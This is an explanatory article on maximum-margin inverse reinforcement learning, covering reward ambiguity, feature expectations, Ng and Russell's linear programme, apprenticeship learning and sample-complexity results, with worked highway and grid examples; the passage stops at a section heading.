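# Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning: choosing a reward that separates the expert from the learner

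## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does behaviour not settle the reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The inverse problem takes the behaviour as input and returns a reward function. Researchers call the observed agent the expert and the agent they train on the recovered reward the learner.

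Many reward functions explain any given behaviour equally well, and some explain every possible behaviour. To choose among them, the earliest inverse reinforcement learning algorithms picked the reward under which the expert outperforms competing policies by the widest margin. This rule is closely related to the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting points into two groups.

### The Markov decision process

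Both the forward and the inverse problem need a description of the world in which the agent acts, and most of the literature uses the Markov decision process (MDP). For a car on a three-lane highway, it has these parts:

- The states are the situations the car can be in, such as its lane and the positions of the cars nearby.
- The actions are what the driver can do in a state: hold the lane, or steer left or right.
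- The transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They are probabilities because other drivers are unpredictable.
- The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value.
- The reward function R(s) gives the payoff for being in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a policy for driving covers every traffic situation, including those the driver never meets. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], summed over all future steps. With γ = 0.9, a policy that earns 1 point at every step has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

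Once the reward is specified, standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy. In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown but the rest of the decision problem is known.

### Two reasons for wanting the reward

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse question of which reward function an agent is optimising, given observations of its behaviour and a model of its environment. Economists had independently reached much the same question. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this work in econometrics, which aims to infer people's preferences from their choices over time.

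One reason to infer an agent's reward is to understand the agent. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Knowing an agent's preferences also lets an analyst predict its behaviour under conditions nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, at rates that hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated how the same owners would respond to other tax rates.

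The other reason is to teach a machine a task whose reward is hard to write down. In chess the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving is harder because a good driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for one lane and a reluctance to keep changing lanes, and a reward function has to put a number on each. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify such a function. In practice, they wrote, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car that has to merge in front of or behind another. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the two cars' speeds closer and −1 for each that drives them apart. This reward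 covers one aspect of a good merge but leaves out how much room the merging car should keep from the cars ahead and behind.

Showing a machine how to drive is much easier than writing a reward for driving, and the machine could simply copy the driver. In behavioural cloning, a program does this by learning a direct mapping from states to actions, called a policy, as it would learn to label photographs. This works better than replaying the expert's exact path, which fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time. But Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a reward transfers better than a policy does. A small change in the environment, such as in how reliably the car responds to the wheel, can make a learned policy useless while leaving the driver's goals unchanged.

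A reward inferred from behaviour can be used both to understand what people value and to plan for them. Rawat and Rust describe work on Google Maps that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to find out how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes computed from that reward scored 16 to 24 per cent better than the existing ones on the project's measure of quality.

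### Many rewards for one behaviour

If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward is therefore a correct answer to the inverse problem as stated so far, whatever the expert does. A reward under which all policies tie is called degenerate.

Ruling out the zero reward leaves the same problem with other constant rewards. If every state has the same reward c, every policy has value c/(1 − γ), so all policies tie again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a constant reward as an example of this remaining problem. A solver told only to find a reward that fits may return a constant one, depending on how it breaks ties.

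Rewards that distinguish between policies are ambiguous too. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, and adding a constant c to the reward in every state raises every value by c/(1 − γ). Neither change alters the ranking of policies, so the same policies remain optimal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that the optimal policies also stay the same if γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. When the added terms are discounted and summed over a whole trajectory, they cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. They also proved that any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the particular MDP.

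That last condition matters because inverse reinforcement learning deals with one particular MDP, in which many further rewards can explain the expert's behaviour. Take the three-lane highway with no other traffic and γ = 0.9. At each step the car can stay in its lane or move across by one. The expert always moves right until it reaches the right-hand lane, then stays there. This policy is optimal in every state under a reward that gives 1 in the right lane, 0.5 in the middle and 0 on the left. It is also optimal in every state under a reward that gives 1 on the right, 0 in the middle and 0.5 on the left. Under this second reward, a car that starts in the left lane gets a discounted total of 5 by staying there, but 8.6 by crossing to the right. Scaling, adding a constant or potential-based shaping cannot turn one reward into the other. If roadworks closed the right lane, the best policy would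 be to drive in the middle lane under the first reward and in the left lane under the second.

Even an observer who knew the expert's entire policy could not choose between these two rewards, so more footage of the same road would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that the problem is ill-posed even under perfect information about optimal behaviour. Watching the same expert somewhere else, for example beside the roadworks, does help. For agents that also receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, resolve the ambiguity. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) mentions a similar result for a fully rational human to whom the observer can assign a sequence of tasks. Both results need more than the usual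 input of one expert in one environment.

A reward is consistent if the expert's policy is optimal under it. The set of all consistent rewards, also called the feasible reward set, always contains the degenerate rewards and usually many others.

### Features and feature expectations

A reward function that assigns a separate number to every state of a real highway has far too many unknowns. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward depends on a short list of measured properties, or features: whether the car is in the right lane, whether it has just hit something, how close the car in front is. Write φ(s) for the list of feature measurements in state s, each between 0 and 1, and w for a list of weights of the same length. The reward is then linear:

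R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The weights set the trade-offs between features. A large negative weight on collisions and a small positive one on the right lane describe a driver who likes the right lane but will leave it to avoid a crash. If a driver cares about the scenery and no feature measures it, no weight vector is correct. This restriction disappears if every state has its own feature, because any reward function is then linear in the features.

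Linearity brings a large simplification, which Abbeel and Ng derive in three lines:

1. The value of a policy π is the average discounted reward it collects, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)].
2. Substituting the linear reward turns this into E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)].
3. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum and the average, which leaves w·E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)].

The part that multiplies w in the last line contains no reward. It is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. Abbeel and Ng call it the policy's feature expectations and write it µ(π), so that

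value of π = w·µ(π).

A policy may be an enormous table of actions for every traffic situation, but computing its value requires only k numbers from it, one per feature. These numbers define a point in k-dimensional space. An observer can estimate the expert's point, µ_E, without knowing the reward or the policy, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded drive and averaging the totals over the drives.

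The reward is ambiguous in this setting too. A weight vector w is consistent with the expert's behaviour when w·µ_E is at least as large as w·µ(π) for every policy π. The zero vector is consistent, and so is any positive multiple of a consistent w. If the features include one indicator per lane, and exactly one of these equals 1 at any time, then raising all the lane weights of a consistent w by the same amount adds a constant to the reward, so the new weights are also consistent.

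### Margins and support vector machines

Once each policy is represented as a point, choosing a reward is a geometry problem. Suppose there are only two features, being in the right lane and keeping a safe gap to the car in front, and only four policies to compare. Multiplying the feature expectations by 1 − γ puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where each value is roughly the share of time the feature is present.

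| Policy | Right lane | Safe gap | Value when w = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.20 |
| A: keeps right, tailgates | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B: keeps its distance, stays left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| C: careless about both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

A reward for the right lane alone, w = (1, 0), is not consistent, because A scores 0.9 and the expert scores only 0.8. A reward for the safe gap alone, w = (0, 1), is consistent, but the expert scores only slightly higher than B, 0.9 to 0.8. With the mixed weights in the table, the expert scores 0.5 more than the next-best policies. This lead over the best competing policy is called the margin.

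Doubling the weights doubles every lead, so the margin is meaningful only if the size of w is limited. All three weight vectors here have length 1, and (0.6, 0.8) gives the widest margin of any vector of that length. The point halfway between A and B, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.5 from the expert's point, and no weight vector of length 1 can give the expert a lead of more than that distance over both A and B.

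In a drawing, the set of points where 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.95 is a straight line with the expert on one side and the other three policies on the other. With three features the boundary would be a flat plane, and with more it is a separating hyperplane. The weight vector is perpendicular to it and points towards the expert's side. The expert, A and B each lie 0.25 from the line, so the empty strip between the two groups is 0.5 wide, the same as the margin. (Textbooks often call half the strip's width the margin.)

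A support vector machine finds this boundary. It takes a set of labelled points, here +1 for the expert and −1 for everything else, and returns the hyperplane that separates the two groups with the widest empty strip around it. The points on the edges of the strip, here the expert, A and B, are called support vectors. They alone determine the hyperplane, so C could move anywhere on its own side of the strip without changing it.

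In ordinary classification, a wide margin helps new points near the old ones fall on the correct side. In inverse reinforcement learning, maximising the margin rules out zero and constant rewards, which give every policy the same value and so have a margin of 0, whenever some other reward puts the expert strictly ahead. Limiting the size of w also removes the choice between a reward and its multiples. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used a margin of this general kind in a linear programme, and Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 algorithm around the hyperplane. However, using the margin to choose among non-degenerate rewards that are consistent with the expert's behaviour is a convention, because the expert's driving fits w = (0, 1) as well as it fits (0.6, 0.8).

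### Recovering the reward and matching the expert

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) distinguish two aims, recovering the reward R and then using it to find a good policy. According to *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), most algorithms of the following decade were designed for the second aim, called apprenticeship learning, with less concern for the expert's actual reward.

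Apprenticeship learning can succeed without recovering the expert's reward. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations equal the expert's, (0.8, 0.9) in the table. Its value w·µ(π) then equals the expert's for every w, including the expert's true w, which the learner may never have found. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward, and that their guarantees depend only on matching feature expectations. Those guarantees hold in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Someone who wants to predict what the expert would do beside the roadworks, or to know what the expert cares about, needs the reward itself.

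The two aims also need different tests. Arora and Doshi point out that comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is not very informative, because two rewards can differ by a constant everywhere and still produce identical behaviour, while two that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states where the policies differ can also mislead, because a single wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task but barely change the count. They settle on comparing the values of the expert's and learner's policies under the true reward, a measure called the inverse learning error. It is zero whenever the learner does as well as the expert, whatever reward the learner has inferred, so it tests apprenticeship but not recovery. Researchers can compute it only when they know the true reward, usually because they wrote it for the experiment.

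## How did Ng and Russell use a margin to choose a reward?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest version of the problem. The world has a finite number of states, and the observer knows every transition probability and the expert's policy, which is its action in every state. They worked out which rewards make that policy optimal, then used a margin to pick one. The paper also gives two algorithms for harder cases, one for worlds with too many states to list and one for experts known only through recorded trajectories.

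### The optimality condition

The states are numbered from 1 to N, and the reward is a vector R with one entry per state. For each action a, P_a is the N × N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that a leads from state i to state j. To keep the notation short, the actions in each state are relabeled so that the expert's choice is always a1. On the highway, a1 might mean "steer right" in one state and "hold the lane" in another.

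Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation:

1. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so V = R + γP_a1V.
2. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.
3. The policy is optimal exactly when the expert could not gain in any state by taking another action once and then returning to the policy. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the action, so only the next state matters: P_a1V ≥ P_aV for every other action a.
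4. Substituting step 2 into step 3 gives the condition on R.

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1.

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. R holds the immediate rewards. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits the expert makes to state j after starting in state i. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy. The factor P_a1 − P_a is the difference between the two actions' transition probabilities. Row i of the whole product is therefore how much higher the expected value of the next state is when the expert's action is taken in state i instead of a.

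With k actions, the condition is N(k − 1) linear inequalities. Together with a limit on the size of the rewards, they enclose a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every point in it is a consistent reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* still describes the feasible reward set this way, using non-negative rewards that add up to 1.

The polytope includes the zero reward and the other constant rewards, which make the left side of every inequality exactly 0. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one turns ≥ into >. Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this removes the zero reward but leaves rewards arbitrarily close to it. For example, if R satisfies the strict inequalities, so does a millionth of R.

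### The linear programme

Ng and Russell therefore added an objective. Write P_a(i) for row i of P_a. Among the rewards that satisfy the condition, with every entry between −Rmax and Rmax, their programme finds the one that maximises

Σᵢ min over a ≠ a1 of [(P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁.

The first term is the margin, which adds up, over all states, the gap in value between the expert's action and the second-best action. It considers departures from the expert's policy in one state at a time, whereas the margin between driving styles in the earlier table compares whole policies.

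The second term penalizes large rewards. ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R, and the observer sets λ. The penalty grows at the same rate with the absolute value of every entry, so it tends to push entries that add little to the margin all the way to zero. This produces a sparse reward, with non-zero values in only a few states.

Juneja (2020), in a student review of the paper, asked how the problem could be a linear programme when minimums and absolute values are not linear. The standard method is to add variables. Each state i gets a number tᵢ that can be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and the programme maximises the sum of the tᵢ, so each tᵢ ends up equal to the smallest gap. A similar method handles the absolute values. In a linear programme, every local optimum is also a global optimum, so a solver cannot get stuck at a worse solution. Zhu and colleagues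 stress this advantage for neuroscience, where later analyses may depend on getting the same reward each time.

Doubling R doubles both the margin and the penalty, so it also doubles the score. If any permitted reward has a positive score, scaling it up raises that score, so the best reward always has some entry at the limit Rmax. If no reward has a positive score, zero is an optimal answer. As λ increases, the solution therefore jumps to zero at a critical value instead of shrinking smoothly. Vaidyanath calls this jump a phase transition and recommends a λ just below it, where the reward is simplest without being zero. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the critical value, but in practice they search for it by repeatedly halving an interval. Rmax affects only the scale of the answer, so it can be any positive number.

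### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, A and B. From either one, a1 leads to A and a2 leads to B. The expert always takes a1, and γ = 0.5.

An expert in A stays there, so V_A = R_A + 0.5V_A, which gives V_A = 2R_A. An expert in B collects R_B and then moves to A, so V_B = R_B + 0.5V_A = R_A + R_B. In both states the gap between the actions is V_A − V_B = R_A − R_B. The condition reduces to R_A ≥ R_B, and the objective is

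2(R_A − R_B) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|).

Each unit that R_A rises above zero, or that R_B falls below it, adds 2 − λ to the objective. With Rmax = 1 and λ below 2, both entries therefore go to their limits, and the chosen reward is (1, −1). With λ above 2, any move away from zero lowers the objective, so the chosen reward is (0, 0). At exactly 2, many rewards tie.

The expert's true rewards might be 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, or 1 and −1, or 0.9 and −0.1. The expert behaves identically in all three cases, so the programme returns (1, −1) each time. This answer ranks A and B correctly but doesn't show how large their rewards are. As with the roadworks on the highway, this matters once the choices change. Suppose the true rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, a new state C with reward 0 becomes available, and A closes. The expert will prefer B to C, but an agent trained with rewards of −1 for B and 0 for C will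 prefer C.

### Why both choices are heuristics

Ng and Russell described the objective as a set of "natural heuristics" for removing degeneracy. The optimality condition follows from the assumption that the expert behaves optimally, but the margin and the penalty do not. An expert who slightly prefers A to B takes the same actions as one who strongly prefers it, so choosing the reward with the largest gap means assuming a strong preference without evidence. The penalty reflects a preference for simple explanations, like the penalties statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Ng and Russell acknowledged that other heuristics might be useful.

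Small changes to the heuristics can change the answer. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, presents the programme with the gaps to all the rival actions added together, instead of only the gap to the second-best. The two versions agree when there is a single rival action. To see them diverge, add a third state C and an action a3 that leads to it, and let the expert still always go to A. Both versions have the same condition, that R_A is at least as large as R_B and R_C. With Rmax = 1, they return these rewards for (A, B, C):

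| Penalty λ | Gap to second-best action | Gaps to all rival actions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| 1.5 to 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| 3 to 6 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Above 6 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Widening the gap to the second-best action requires lowering both B and C, which incurs the penalty twice for one gain, so the second-best version stops lowering them at a smaller λ. An observer cannot determine from the expert's behaviour which column, or which row, is right.

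A simple reward may also be hard to learn from. A single reward at a distant goal is very sparse, so a learner that explores at random gets no guidance until it happens to reach the goal. Vaidyanath notes that Ng and Russell hoped in later work to find rewards that are easy to learn from.

### Worlds with too many states to list

When a state includes continuous quantities such as position and speed, R cannot be a list with one entry per state. Ng and Russell's second algorithm assumes a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), and solves for the weights w. Values are then also linear in w, so the optimality condition is still a set of linear inequalities, now in w.

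This version has infinitely many states and therefore infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm checks them only at a large random sample of states. The chosen features may also be too crude to express any reward that makes the expert optimal, apart from degenerate ones. Ng and Russell therefore allowed inequalities to be violated with a penalty, which later margin methods call slack. Each gap x enters the objective as p(x), where p(x) = x if x is zero or positive and p(x) = 2x if x is negative. A shortfall of 1 therefore lowers the objective as much as a lead of 2 raises it. The programme also limits the size of the weights.

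The penalty does not rule out violations, even where the programme could avoid them. Suppose that one reward gives gaps of 1 and 1 in two sampled states, and another gives gaps of 5 and −1. The first reward is consistent with the expert's choices in both states and scores 2. The second makes the expert's action wrong in one state but scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the programme chooses it. Unlike the first algorithm, this one can therefore return a reward under which the expert's policy is suboptimal.

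### Experts known only from recorded trajectories

The third algorithm is closest to practice, because nobody has a table of what a human driver would do in every situation. It requires no explicit transition probabilities, but it does require a way to simulate trajectories and a reinforcement learning method that can find an optimal policy for any given reward. It compares whole policies from a fixed starting state:

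1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, µ_E, from the recorded trajectories.
2. Choose a random policy as the first competitor and estimate its feature expectations from simulated trajectories.
3. Solve a linear programme for the weights that maximise the sum of p(w·µ_E − w·µ(π)) over all competitors π found so far, with a limit on the size of each weight.
4. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the list of competitors, and return to step 3.

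Each new competitor is the policy that scores highest under the current guess at the reward. If it scores higher than the expert, the guess is flawed, and the next linear programme must take the new policy into account.

In the earlier table of driving policies, the expert's point is (0.8, 0.9), for time in the right lane and time with a safe gap. Suppose the first competitor is A, the tailgater, at (0.9, 0.2), and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. The expert's lead over A is −0.1w₁ + 0.7w₂, which is largest, at 0.8, when w = (−1, 1). This reward penalises the right lane because A uses it slightly more than the expert does. B, which stays left and keeps its distance, scores highest of the four policies under this reward, with 0.7 compared with the expert's 0.1.

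With B on the list, the weights (−1, 1) score 0.8 for the lead over A and −1.2 for the deficit against B, which total −0.4. The best weights are now (1, 1), which put the expert ahead of A by 0.6 and B by 0.8. No policy in the table beats the expert under this reward, so the search can stop.

These weights differ from the (0.6, 0.8) that gave the widest margin earlier. Scaled to length 1, (1, 1) gives the expert a lead of only 0.42 over its closest rival, compared with 0.5 for (0.6, 0.8). The linear programme maximises the sum of the leads, whereas the quadratic programme that Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004 maximises the smallest lead.

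The procedure has no firm stopping rule. In Vaidyanath's account, it continues until the user is "satisfied", while The Gradient describes stopping after a large number of rounds. Each round also requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Parr considers the algorithm an important first step, but not very practical or efficient.

### Experiments

Ng and Russell tried their methods on small problems whose true rewards they knew. The programmer Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, has since rebuilt three of them, one for each algorithm:

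- In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent travels from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, where the episode ends. It moves in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it goes in a random direction instead.
- In the mountain-car task, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 per step until it does. The state consists of position and velocity. The recovered reward depends only on position, through 26 bell-shaped features.
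- A continuous version of the grid replaces the squares with points in a unit square. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise, and the true reward is 1 in one corner region and 0 elsewhere.

Shaz-5 describes the first reward in the rebuilt versions as close to the true one, the second as capturing the true reward's structure and the third as reasonable. The two grids are favourable tests, because their true rewards are zero almost everywhere and the algorithms look for clear-cut or simple rewards. The Gradient reproduces a figure from the original paper in which the estimated reward for the grid becomes simpler as λ rises. A high λ works well when the true reward is a single goal, but it would erase the preferences of an expert who had many small ones.

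Zhu and colleagues ran the first programme on a larger grid, 16 × 16 with five actions, and solved it in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94 per cent of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so the other 6 per cent are presumably ties in which the solver picked a different, equally good action.

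They also tested an expert agent on a 48 × 48 grid, chasing a reward that moves whenever the agent collects it. No fixed reward makes the whole record optimal, so the original programme tends to return zero. Zhu and colleagues instead split the record of 2,022 actions at the moments when the reward moved and solved a separate programme for each segment, with constraints only for the states visited in it. In every segment, the state with the highest recovered reward was the reward's true location. The researchers supplied the splitting points, which an observer would normally have to estimate.

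### Learning the planning horizon along with the reward

Ng and Russell's programme takes the discount factor γ as given. γ sets how far ahead the expert plans. A reward 50 steps away counts for 61 per cent as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.99, but only 0.5 per cent as much when γ = 0.9. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer with little data should use a lower γ than the expert's and learn it together with the reward.

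Their argument is about overfitting. With a γ near 1, distant rewards can justify almost any action now, so a huge number of policies are optimal under some reward. A few demonstrations cannot single out the right one. A lower γ leaves fewer policies to choose from, at the cost of planning less far ahead than the expert does. Suppose the true discount factor is γ₀, the observer has N recorded state–action pairs, there are |S| states, and |Π_γ| policies can be optimal at discount factor γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss of value relative to the expert is at most

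[2Rmax/(1 − γ)²] · √[ln(|S||Π_γ|/δ)/(2N)] + (γ₀ − γ)Rmax/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)].

The first term comes from estimating the reward with limited data, and it grows with γ. The second comes from planning over too short a horizon, and it is zero when γ = γ₀. The sum may be smallest at an intermediate value of γ.

The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100Rmax, but the second term alone is 90Rmax at γ = 0.9. Xu and colleagues' proof that only one policy is possible at γ = 0 also assumes that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If the reward can depend freely on the action, an observer can justify any behaviour at γ = 0 by rewarding exactly what the expert did.

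The experiments test the idea more directly. Xu and colleagues adapted the linear programme to demonstrations that cover only some of the states. They dropped the λ penalty, so that a preference for sparse rewards would not affect the comparison, and required the expert's action to be strictly best in the demonstrated states. They also adapted maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a later method that chooses the reward under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. There were four tasks, all with γ₀ = 0.99:

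- a 10 × 10 grid with 4 randomly placed goals;
- a 15 × 15 grid with 6 goals;
- a 10 × 10 "objectworld", in which coloured objects determine the reward linearly;
- an objectworld with a non-linear reward.

For each task they generated 10 random environments. To choose γ, they set aside 20 per cent of the demonstrations and fitted a reward to the rest at each of 20 candidate values. They kept the value whose policy differed from the expert's action in the fewest states of the demonstrations set aside.

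In all four tasks, for both methods and at every amount of data, the best γ was below 0.99. When data were scarce, mistakes typically fell as γ rose to a middle value, then climbed steeply as it rose further. With plentiful data, the linear programme made few mistakes even at very low γ, where it does little more than copy the expert's action in each state. The γ chosen by cross-validation did almost as well as one chosen with access to the expert's action in every state, and clearly better than the true γ₀.

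These results are about behaviour. Counting mismatched states has the weakness that Arora and Doshi identified. The error bound relies on showing that some reward consistent with the estimated policy is near the true one, but the linear programme may return a different consistent reward. An observer who deliberately uses the wrong γ may predict the expert's actions better, but the experiments did not measure whether the recovered reward was closer to the expert's.

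## When does a separating reward exist, and how much data does it take to find one?

The linear programme in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the transition probabilities as given. In practice, an observer usually has to estimate them by watching what happens after each action, and the estimates contain errors. A reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the estimated probabilities may therefore fail to do so under the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a suitable reward exists and how much data an observer needs to find one despite these errors.

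### Rejected actions as points

For each state i, and each action a that the expert rejects there, let

F_ai = (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹.

F_ai is one row of the matrix in Ng and Russell's optimality condition. It has one entry for each of the N states, so it is a point in N-dimensional space. Each entry is the change in expected discounted visits to that state, from the next step on, when the expert takes action a1 instead of a in state i. The product F_ai·R is the resulting difference in value between the two actions.

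Optimality requires F_ai·R to be zero or positive for every point. Geometrically, R is perpendicular to a hyperplane through the origin, and every point must lie on that hyperplane or on the side R points towards. Each point represents a single departure from the expert's policy, rather than a whole policy as in the earlier table of driving styles, and the task is to separate all the points from the origin.

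The coordinates of every F_ai sum to zero because both actions lead to the same total of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), so constant rewards always satisfy the condition.

### Inside, on the edge or outside

Whether any other reward satisfies it depends on the convex hull of the points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three regimes, according to where the origin lies relative to the hull. All three can occur in a small world with γ = 0.5 and states A, B and C, where an agent can stay in its current state or move to either of the others.

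| Position of the origin | Example of an expert | Rewards that explain the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the hull (Regime 1) | Stays wherever it is | Constant rewards only |
| On the boundary (Regime 2) | Stays in A and in B, moves from C to A | R_A = R_B ≥ R_C |
| Outside the hull (Regime 3) | Always goes to A | R_A ≥ R_B and R_A ≥ R_C |

When the origin is inside the hull, every hyperplane through it has points on both sides. The expert who never moves would need each of A, B and C to be at least as good as the other two. No non-constant reward works in this case. Komanduru and Honorio write that no nonzero reward does, but constant rewards always work. "Inside" also has to mean inside relative to the flat set of points whose coordinates sum to zero.

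When the origin is on the boundary, a suitable hyperplane exists but always passes through at least one of the points. In the example, leaving A for B gives the point (2, −2, 0) and leaving B for A gives (−2, 2, 0). Because these points are opposite each other, only rewards with R_A = R_B keep both off the wrong side of the hyperplane. The expert's policy is then optimal but never the only optimal one, because moving from A to B loses no reward. A small estimation error in either point can put the origin inside the hull or outside it, so no finite amount of data can settle where the origin really lies relative to the hull.

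When the origin is outside, the hyperplane can tilt and still separate, so infinitely many rewards explain the expert, even if multiples of the same reward count as one. Some of these rewards make the expert's policy strictly better than every alternative. A finite sample can be enough only in this regime.

### The smallest reward that keeps every gap open

Komanduru and Honorio call a problem β-strictly separable if there is a reward R* with ‖R*‖₁ = 1 and F_ai·R* ≥ β > 0 for every state and every rejected action. The largest such β is a margin, the smallest gap between the expert's action and any alternative under the best reward with ℓ₁ norm 1. It also equals the distance from the origin to the hull, measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate, so every problem with the origin outside the hull has some positive β.

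Writing F̂_ai for the estimated points, their programme is to

minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F̂_ai·R ≥ 1 for every state i and every rejected action a.

Because the gaps scale with the reward, finding the smallest reward with gaps of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the reward of fixed size with the largest minimum gap. This is a one-class support vector machine, which treats the origin as the second class. It measures the size of R with the L1 norm instead of the usual Euclidean norm, so the problem remains a linear programme and tends to return sparse rewards. The constraints rule out zero and constant rewards, and there is no penalty λ to choose.

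### Why an error of β/2 does no harm

Suppose that no coordinate of any estimated point is wrong by more than ε. For any reward R, the true and estimated gaps then differ by at most ε‖R‖₁. The proof takes four steps:

1. The reward R* has true gaps of at least β, so its estimated gaps are at least β − ε. If ε is below β, dividing R* by β − ε gives a reward that meets all the constraints and has size 1/(β − ε).
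2. The programme returns the smallest reward that meets the constraints. Its solution R̂ therefore has size at most 1/(β − ε).
3. The estimated gaps of R̂ are at least 1, so its true gaps are at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁, which is at least 1 − ε/(β − ε).
4. That number is zero or positive whenever ε ≤ β/2.

The expert's policy is then optimal under the true dynamics, even though the observer never knew them. This argument depends on minimising the size of the reward, because a large reward would magnify small errors. Smaller errors guarantee a larger gap. When ε = β/3, for example, every true gap is at least 0.5. For errors between β/2 and β, the programme still has a solution, but the expert's policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal under the true dynamics.

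An observer does not know β, which depends on the true dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio point out that the first half of step 3 provides a check that does not require β. If the observer can bound ε and the recovered reward is smaller than 1/ε, the true gaps must all be positive.

The margin protects the expert's optimality but does not determine a unique reward. In the earlier two-state example, where the expert always moves to A, every F_ai is (1, −1) and β = 1. The programme minimises |R_A| + |R_B| subject to R_A − R_B ≥ 1. The minimum is 1, and every reward (t, t − 1) with t between 0 and 1 attains it. For example, (1, 0) makes A attractive and B neutral, while (0, −1) makes A neutral and B unpleasant, but both tolerate exactly the same errors. No solution gives B a positive reward, so the earlier problem with the new state C remains.

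This happens in larger problems too. Adding a constant to every reward leaves all the gaps unchanged, so the programme's solution uses the constant that minimises the total size of the rewards. As a result, at most half the states have a positive reward and at most half a negative one, even if the expert likes every state.

### The number of samples

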